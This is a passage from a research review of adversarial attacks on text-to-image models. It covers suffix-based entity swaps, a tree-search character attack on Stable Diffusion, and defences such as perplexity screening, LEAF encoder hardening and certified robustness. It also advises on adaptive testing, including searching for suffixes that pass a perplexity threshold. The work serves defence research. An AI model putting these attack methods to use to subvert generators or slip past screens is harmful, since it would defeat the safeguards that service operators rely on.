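An even split gives a score of 0, and ten images of the same kind give a score of 1. The service passes if its score is no higher than the one the owner measured.

The new method's accuracy averaged 0.96 across the five models, compared with 0.60 for TVN, an earlier method that needs several other models for reference. Its only mistake was accepting another model as version 2.1. But the sample is small, since 0.96 means 24 correct decisions out of 25. The accuracy figures also imply five decisions per model for the new method and six for TVN, so the two averages may not be directly comparable.

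More seriously, random noise can make the genuine model fail under the passing rule. Suppose its images match the original prompt half the time on average, and the owner gets a five–five split. The customer must then get the same split, which happens only about 25% of the time. If the owner got a six–four split, the genuine model would still fail about a third of the time.

Zhao and colleagues report that the genuine model passed every time. This would be surprising if each test used fresh noise, so the tests may have reused images or noise. A practical test would need more images and some margin for error.

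The method could distinguish Openjourney and Dreamlike Photoreal, both fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A suffix can still work on several related models if it moves the prompt well past a model's border, while one that stops right at the border may produce mixed images on only one of them.

### What changes with newer text encoders

None of these five models has the kind of text encoder that most newer generators use. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses two CLIP encoders and T5, while FLUX.1 takes its word-by-word hidden states from T5 and only one pooled vector from CLIP. Some systems from 2025 and 2026 use language models instead, such as Qwen2.5-VL in Qwen-Image and a Mistral model in FLUX.2 dev.

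A limited literature search found no direct test of token-gradient entity swaps on any of these systems. Their designs suggest that the attack would have to change in several ways.

When a model uses several text encoders, a suffix that works against one may not change the image enough. CLIP and T5 also split text into different tokens, so a one-hot gradient from CLIP can't rank T5's vocabulary. A search could still shortlist candidates with one encoder, decode them to text, and compute their exact scores with all the encoders.

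T5 would give the attacker one new advantage. Its encoder has no causal mask, so a suffix can directly change the hidden state of the earlier word "human". But T5 was trained only on text and has no matching image encoder, so MMP-Attack couldn't compare T5's output with a reference picture.

Language-model encoders usually have a causal mask, so here too the suffix cannot change the vectors of earlier words inside the encoder. But generators such as FLUX and Qwen-Image keep updating the text vectors while processing the text and image together, so the suffix may still influence the vector for "human" there.

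The search would also need far more computation. The T5 encoder in FLUX.1 has roughly 40 times as many parameters as the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5. If running time grew in proportion, Shahariar and colleagues' eight-minute attack would take about five hours.

The closest experimental evidence comes from prompt recovery. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PROMPTMINER*, compared several methods on old and new generators. One of their baselines, PH2P, uses gradients through the diffusion model to choose real tokens. These are the CLIP similarities between the original and reproduced pictures for 50 MS-COCO captions:

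| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | FLUX.1 dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| PH2P (gradients) | 0.673 | 0.641 | 0.642 |
| BLIP (ordinary captions) | 0.858 | 0.885 | 0.881 |
| PromptMiner (no gradients) | 0.933 | 0.958 | 0.953 |

PH2P did slightly worse on the newer generators, but it was already far behind ordinary captions on version 1.5. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether new encoders resist gradient-based search in general.

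PromptMiner avoids the encoder. It generates pictures with the target model, measures how similar they are to the original, and uses the result to improve a captioning model's prompt. It got good results with about 100 pictures in each of its two phases. Its scores are helped by using CLIP similarity both to guide the search and to judge the outcome, but it also beat the other methods on a separate measure of visual similarity. The same kind of image feedback could guide an entity swap on any generator, though the search would also have to remove the original object.

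### Tree search instead of gradients

The search in *CAHS-Attack* is grey-box, like Shahgir and colleagues' search, because it computes its scores with CLIP's text encoder, although the paper calls it black-box. Unlike their search, it needs only the encoder's output, not its gradients. This would help an attacker who could use the encoder only through an online service, since someone with a copy of the encoder can compute gradients anyway.

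The attack has two stages. First, a genetic algorithm changes three characters in the prompt itself, which can turn "bicycle" into "bic)cle", and keeps the versions whose embeddings are least similar to the original. Monte Carlo tree search then builds a three-character suffix one character at a time. It completes promising beginnings at random and uses their scores to decide which branches to explore next. Unlike the usual version, it also saves the best random completion it finds.

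The attack is untargeted. The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and prompts for 1,000 object classes, with 50 images per class. These are the results for short prompts such as "A photo of goldfish", where lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Attack | Text similarity to original prompt | CLIP score of images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.279 |
| Zhuang and colleagues' PGD (gradients) | 0.653 | 0.263 |
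| Zhuang and colleagues' genetic algorithm | 0.600 | 0.257 |
| Tree-search suffix only | 0.622 | 0.259 |
| Character changes only | 0.234 | 0.163 |
| Both stages | 0.185 | 0.149 |

The full attack's large advantage over PGD comes almost entirely from changing the prompt's own characters. In a prompt this short, those changes can destroy the name of the object, which a suffix can't do. The tree-search suffix alone performed about as well as PGD. On long prompts, neither lowered the CLIP score, which was 0.318 without an attack, 0.323 with the tree-search suffix and 0.325 with PGD.

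The tree search added little, even in the full attack. Replacing its three chosen characters with a fixed string such as "###" gave a CLIP score of 0.160 on short prompts, compared with 0.149 for the original method.

The paper doesn't report running times or the number of encoder passes, and its baselines don't include GCG, so it can't show whether tree search saves computation. Testing every three-character suffix would be an easy way to find the best one for comparison. With about 95 printable characters, there are 857,375 such suffixes, and testing them all for one prompt would take a little over two hours at the speed of Shahariar and colleagues' search.

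## Detecting suffixes and hardening the text encoder

Someone who runs an image generator can try to catch a suffix before it reaches the text encoder, or retrain the encoder so that small changes to a prompt affect its output less. Researchers have tried both approaches, but mostly on typos, synonyms and fluent prompts. A limited literature search found no test of either against a gradient-guided search for entity-swap suffixes.

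### Screening prompts by perplexity

A perplexity screen rejects prompts that are too improbable according to a language model. If every token has a probability of 1 in 100 given the ones before it, the perplexity is 100.

Unrelated tokens stand out because nothing before them makes them likely. After "a human dancing in the rain", the word "with" is a plausible continuation, but "embarrassing robot thankfully" isn't. Suppose each ordinary token has a probability of 1 in 100 and each suffix token has a probability of 1 in 50,000, roughly the chance of picking it at random from CLIP's vocabulary:

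| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Six-token prompt | 100 |
| Six-token prompt with a five-token suffix | About 1,700 |
| 40-token prompt with the same suffix | About 200 |
| The five suffix tokens alone | 50,000 |

A threshold of 1,000 would catch the suffix on the short prompt but miss it on the long one, where ordinary tokens dominate the average. One solution is to compute perplexity over a short sliding window. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) used a window size of five to screen inputs to text classifiers, because many of the sentences were short. A five-token window would exactly cover a five-token suffix.

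Short prompts cause false alarms because one rare word can dominate the average. If three tokens each have a probability of 1 in 100 and the fourth is an unusual name with a probability of one in a million, the perplexity is 1,000. In a 20-token prompt where the other 19 tokens each have a probability of 1 in 100, the same name would give a perplexity of only about 160. A sliding window causes the same problem in long prompts because it scores every few tokens as a short text.

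Prompts written without adversarial intent can also be improbable. In the aquarium example, the turtle prompt's perplexity was more than twice the fish prompt's. Many people write image prompts as lists of objects, styles and camera settings, which lack the grammar that makes the next word predictable.

The few published measurements for image prompts aren't encouraging. *Erased but Exploitable* (2026) reports a mean perplexity of 505 for the original prompts in a benchmark and 4,736 for a set of incoherent optimised ones, but a separate gibberish detector flagged 51% of the originals. In *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025), a perplexity threshold of 400 flagged ordinary prompts about as often as fluent adversarial ones, or more often, while a threshold of 1,000 missed more than 80% of the adversarial ones. Neither result is a detection rate for suffixes. A suffix of unrelated tokens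 should be easier to catch than a fluent prompt, but the threshold would have to be high enough to let through legitimate prompts written as keyword lists.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem for a busy service. *From Insight to Exploit* used clean text to set a threshold with at most 1% false alarms. Suppose one image prompt in 10,000 contains a suffix, and a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate catches 90% of those prompts. Out of a million prompts, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000.

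Lowering the false-alarm rate also makes a detector miss more attacks. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) measured this trade-off for a detector that uses word frequency instead of perplexity. The detector replaces rare words with more common ones and checks whether a text classifier's confidence changes. At false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%, it caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of altered film reviews, depending on the attack and the rate. For single sentences from reviews, the range was 31.7% to 67.2%. These attacks all replaced words, so the figures don't show how well the detector would catch an added suffix.

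### Training the encoder to ignore small changes

Adversarial training tries to make the text encoder itself more stable. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, applied it to CLIP's text encoder with a method called LEAF. If f₀ is the original encoder, f is the one in training, S is a caption and S′ is an altered version, LEAF looks for the encoder that minimises

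Σ max |f₀(S) − f(S′)|²

The sum is over the training captions, and the maximum is over the permitted changes to each one. This makes it a two-level optimisation: an inner search finds a damaging change, and the outer training step reduces the damage. For each caption, the procedure is:

1. Choose 50 random positions, try a space at each one, and keep the position where it moves the embedding furthest.
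2. Try 50 random characters at that position, and keep the most damaging one.
3. Adjust the encoder so that its embedding of the altered caption moves back towards the original encoder's embedding of the clean caption.

Because the target comes from the original encoder, the new encoder can replace it in Stable Diffusion without any retraining of the U-Net.

The inner search isn't allowed to create new English words. Otherwise, a one-character change could turn "bear" into "beer", and training would teach the encoder to treat the two as the same. When the image encoder was hardened too, CLIP's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, fell from 74.7% to 72.6% with this rule and to 65.5% without it. Without the rule, the embeddings of different class names also moved closer together.

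LEAF's search tests only 100 candidates per caption, which keeps training practical. On a small CLIP model, it attacked a batch of 128 captions in about 3 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for Charmer, a stronger character attack. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained for 30 epochs on 80,000 captions. At those speeds, the attacks alone would take about 17 hours with LEAF and 26 days with Charmer. In a one-epoch comparison, training with either attack produced almost equally robust encoders.

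### Better embeddings, slightly better pictures

To test image generation, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer to find character changes that lowered the similarity between the original and altered prompts. Zhuang and colleagues used the same objective, but Charmer can change characters anywhere in the prompt. The table shows the results for MS-COCO captions. The CLIP score measures how well each picture matches the original caption, so higher is better.

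| Model | Characters changed | CLIP score, original encoder | CLIP score, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0 | 31.5 | 31.0 |
| | 1 | 27.5 | 28.0 |
| | 2 | 23.0 | 25.2 |
| | 4 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| | 1 | 28.3 | 29.4 |
| | 2 | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| | 4 | 19.1 | 22.5 |

When two characters of the prompt were changed, LEAF reduced the loss in CLIP score by about a third on both models. The embeddings improved much more, with the similarity between the original and altered prompts rising from 0.33 to 0.73 on version 1.5. A defence that looks good in embedding space may therefore help the pictures much less.

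One possible reason is that LEAF trains a single vector per caption, while Stable Diffusion uses all 77 hidden states. Training that vector to stay stable doesn't directly prevent the other states from changing.

Hardening reduced performance slightly for images without an attack, by 0.5 points on version 1.5 and 0.1 on XL. Hardening only the text encoder lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 73.4% for the CLIP model that supplies version 1.5's text encoder, and by 0.2 and 1.5 points for two larger models. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues hardened both the text and image encoders, average accuracy on 13 other image-classification tests fell from 71.6% to 66.3%, but these results don't separate the effects of hardening each encoder.

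### Why typo resistance may not stop a suffix

Abad Rocamora and colleagues didn't study changes to whole tokens because they often alter a sentence's meaning. The suffix "chained porsche" adds two English words and 16 characters, counting the spaces. LEAF trains on one-character changes and rules out new words, so nothing in its training resembles this suffix. Zhuang and colleagues' five-character suffixes are much closer to what LEAF trains on and would be a natural next test.

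A spell checker has the same limitation. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks easily broke typo correctors. Even a perfect corrector would leave "chained porsche" unchanged because both words are spelled correctly.

Extending LEAF to suffixes requires allowing more changes and also deciding what the encoder should output, which is unclear. If a prompt about a dancing human ends with "robot", the user may well want a robot in the picture. Training the encoder to return the original prompt's embedding would teach it to ignore legitimate additions too. A better target might be an embedding that produces both the human and the robot, since the suffix contains no instruction to remove the human. But someone would have to write or generate such a target for every training example.

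Hardening could make a targeted search easier. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used PEZ, the continuous-vector search that did well in prompt recovery, to reconstruct 100 captions from their text embeddings. With the CLIP model that version 1.5 uses, PEZ recovered 34% of the words from the original encoder and 46% from the LEAF encoder, and the similarity to the target embedding rose from 0.89 to 0.95. They present this as a benefit because the hardened encoder is easier to interpret. For an entity swap, it suggests the gradients may lead more reliably to words that describe the target. But the experiment had no source prompt to override, so it doesn't show that swaps would succeed more often.

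### What a robustness guarantee covers

Adversarial training can fail against attacks that were not included in the training. Certified robustness instead gives a mathematical guarantee for every change within a stated limit. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) provides such guarantees for text classifiers against synonym substitution and against the reordering, insertion and deletion of words.

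Their method, randomised smoothing, runs a classifier on many noisy copies of a text and returns the most common label. If one label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the text can't overturn the result. For insertions, the method shuffles the word positions and adds Gaussian noise to the word embeddings. The guarantee for the embeddings holds up to a distance of

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

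Here σ is the size of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common label and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 1.28.

A suffix is a simple kind of insertion, because its tokens replace padding at the end of the text. Suppose each suffix token's embedding is at a distance of 1 from the padding embedding it replaces. A one-token suffix is then within the limit of 1.28, but a five-token suffix has a combined distance of √5, or about 2.24. The label might still stay the same with five tokens, but the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

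Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% for two types of classifier on news stories and on product and film reviews. Certified accuracy is the share of texts for which the label is correct and the guarantee applies.

This guarantee doesn't apply to image generation, because it covers a single label from a fixed list. In principle, someone could combine the generator with an image classifier and certify the answer to a question such as "does the picture show a human?" But with 1,000 noisy copies of a prompt and 50 denoising steps per picture, certifying one prompt would take 50,000 denoising steps. The result would also guarantee only the majority answer over the noisy prompts, not the picture a user gets from the original prompt.

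*ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical method that applies to image generators. It estimates how often random typos in a prompt leave the distribution of pictures unchanged. For example, it might alter 10% of the words, turning "dog" into "daog". It generates several pictures from each version of the prompt and uses a statistical test to check whether the altered prompt's pictures match the original text less well. The test can stop early if the answer becomes clear.

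They aim for a statement such as "at least 90% of random typos leave the pictures unchanged, with 95% confidence". This is useful for ordinary users, but a model could meet a much stricter standard and still be vulnerable to a search for the worst case, such as Zhuang and colleagues' attack.

ProTIP also leaves out any change that moves the CLIP embedding too far, because it treats such a change as altering the prompt's meaning. That could exclude the most damaging attacks. ProTIP counts a typo as harmless when the test finds no significant difference, so testing with too few images would make the model look more robust than it is.

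### How to test a defence against suffixes

These are the changes that researchers used to test each method:

| Method | System | Changes in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold in *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* | Image generators | Fluent adversarial prompts |
| Word-frequency detector | Text classifiers | Word substitutions |
| LEAF | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL | One to four characters, chosen by a search |
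| Text-CRS | Text classifiers | Synonyms, reordering, insertions and deletions |
| ProTIP | Image generators | Random typos |

A fair test of any of these defences would let the search adapt to the defence. Zhang and colleagues note in *Text-CRS* that such adaptive attacks can break defences that lack a guarantee. For a hardened encoder, the search should compute its gradients and exact scores with that encoder rather than reuse suffixes found on the original. Abad Rocamora and colleagues appear to have done the equivalent for typos, since their examples show different altered prompts for each encoder. For a perplexity screen, the search should be given the threshold and count only suffixes that pass it.

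The test should also include a search without gradients. A defence might make GCG fail by making the gradients misleading, even though many suffixes still work. RAL, the random-number method from Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark, would be a good check.

Experimenters should run the search on the defended and undefended systems with the same number of candidates, steps and starting points, then give it more steps on the defended system. If the success rate keeps rising, the defence has only made the attack slower.

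Repeated runs matter because an attacker needs only one good suffix. If a defence lowers the success rate of a single run from 26% to 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten independent runs falls only from about 95% to 65%. Runs on the same pair of prompts aren't fully independent, so the experimenters should measure the success rate over repeated runs directly and report it alongside the single-run rate.

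An attack's success should be judged from the generated images, because the size of the shift in the prompt embedding can be a poor guide to the damage. In *T2VAttack*, suffixes from Zhuang and colleagues' methods shifted the prompt embeddings of ModelScope, a video generator, by 0.14 to 0.26 on average, but lowered the score for how well the video matched the prompt by only about 3 points. An attack that used the generated videos to choose one word to add to the prompt shifted the embeddings by a similar amount, 0.21, but lowered the score by 25 points.

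The same experiments show why a defence needs a control. HunyuanVideo, another video generator, rewrites prompts before using them. An added word still lowered its motion score from 72.1 to 42.2, although *T2VAttack* claims that rewriting "effectively neutralizes" such words. The other three generators lost between 42 and 63 points, so rewriting may have helped, but HunyuanVideo differs from them in many other ways. Running the same attack on HunyuanVideo with rewriting switched off would show how much of the difference comes from rewriting.

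Finally, the test needs benign prompts that look like attacks, such as "a human dancing in the rain, robot, umbrella, neon lights". A screen that rejects this prompt, or an encoder that leaves out the robot, would stop some suffixes by making the generator worse at following instructions.
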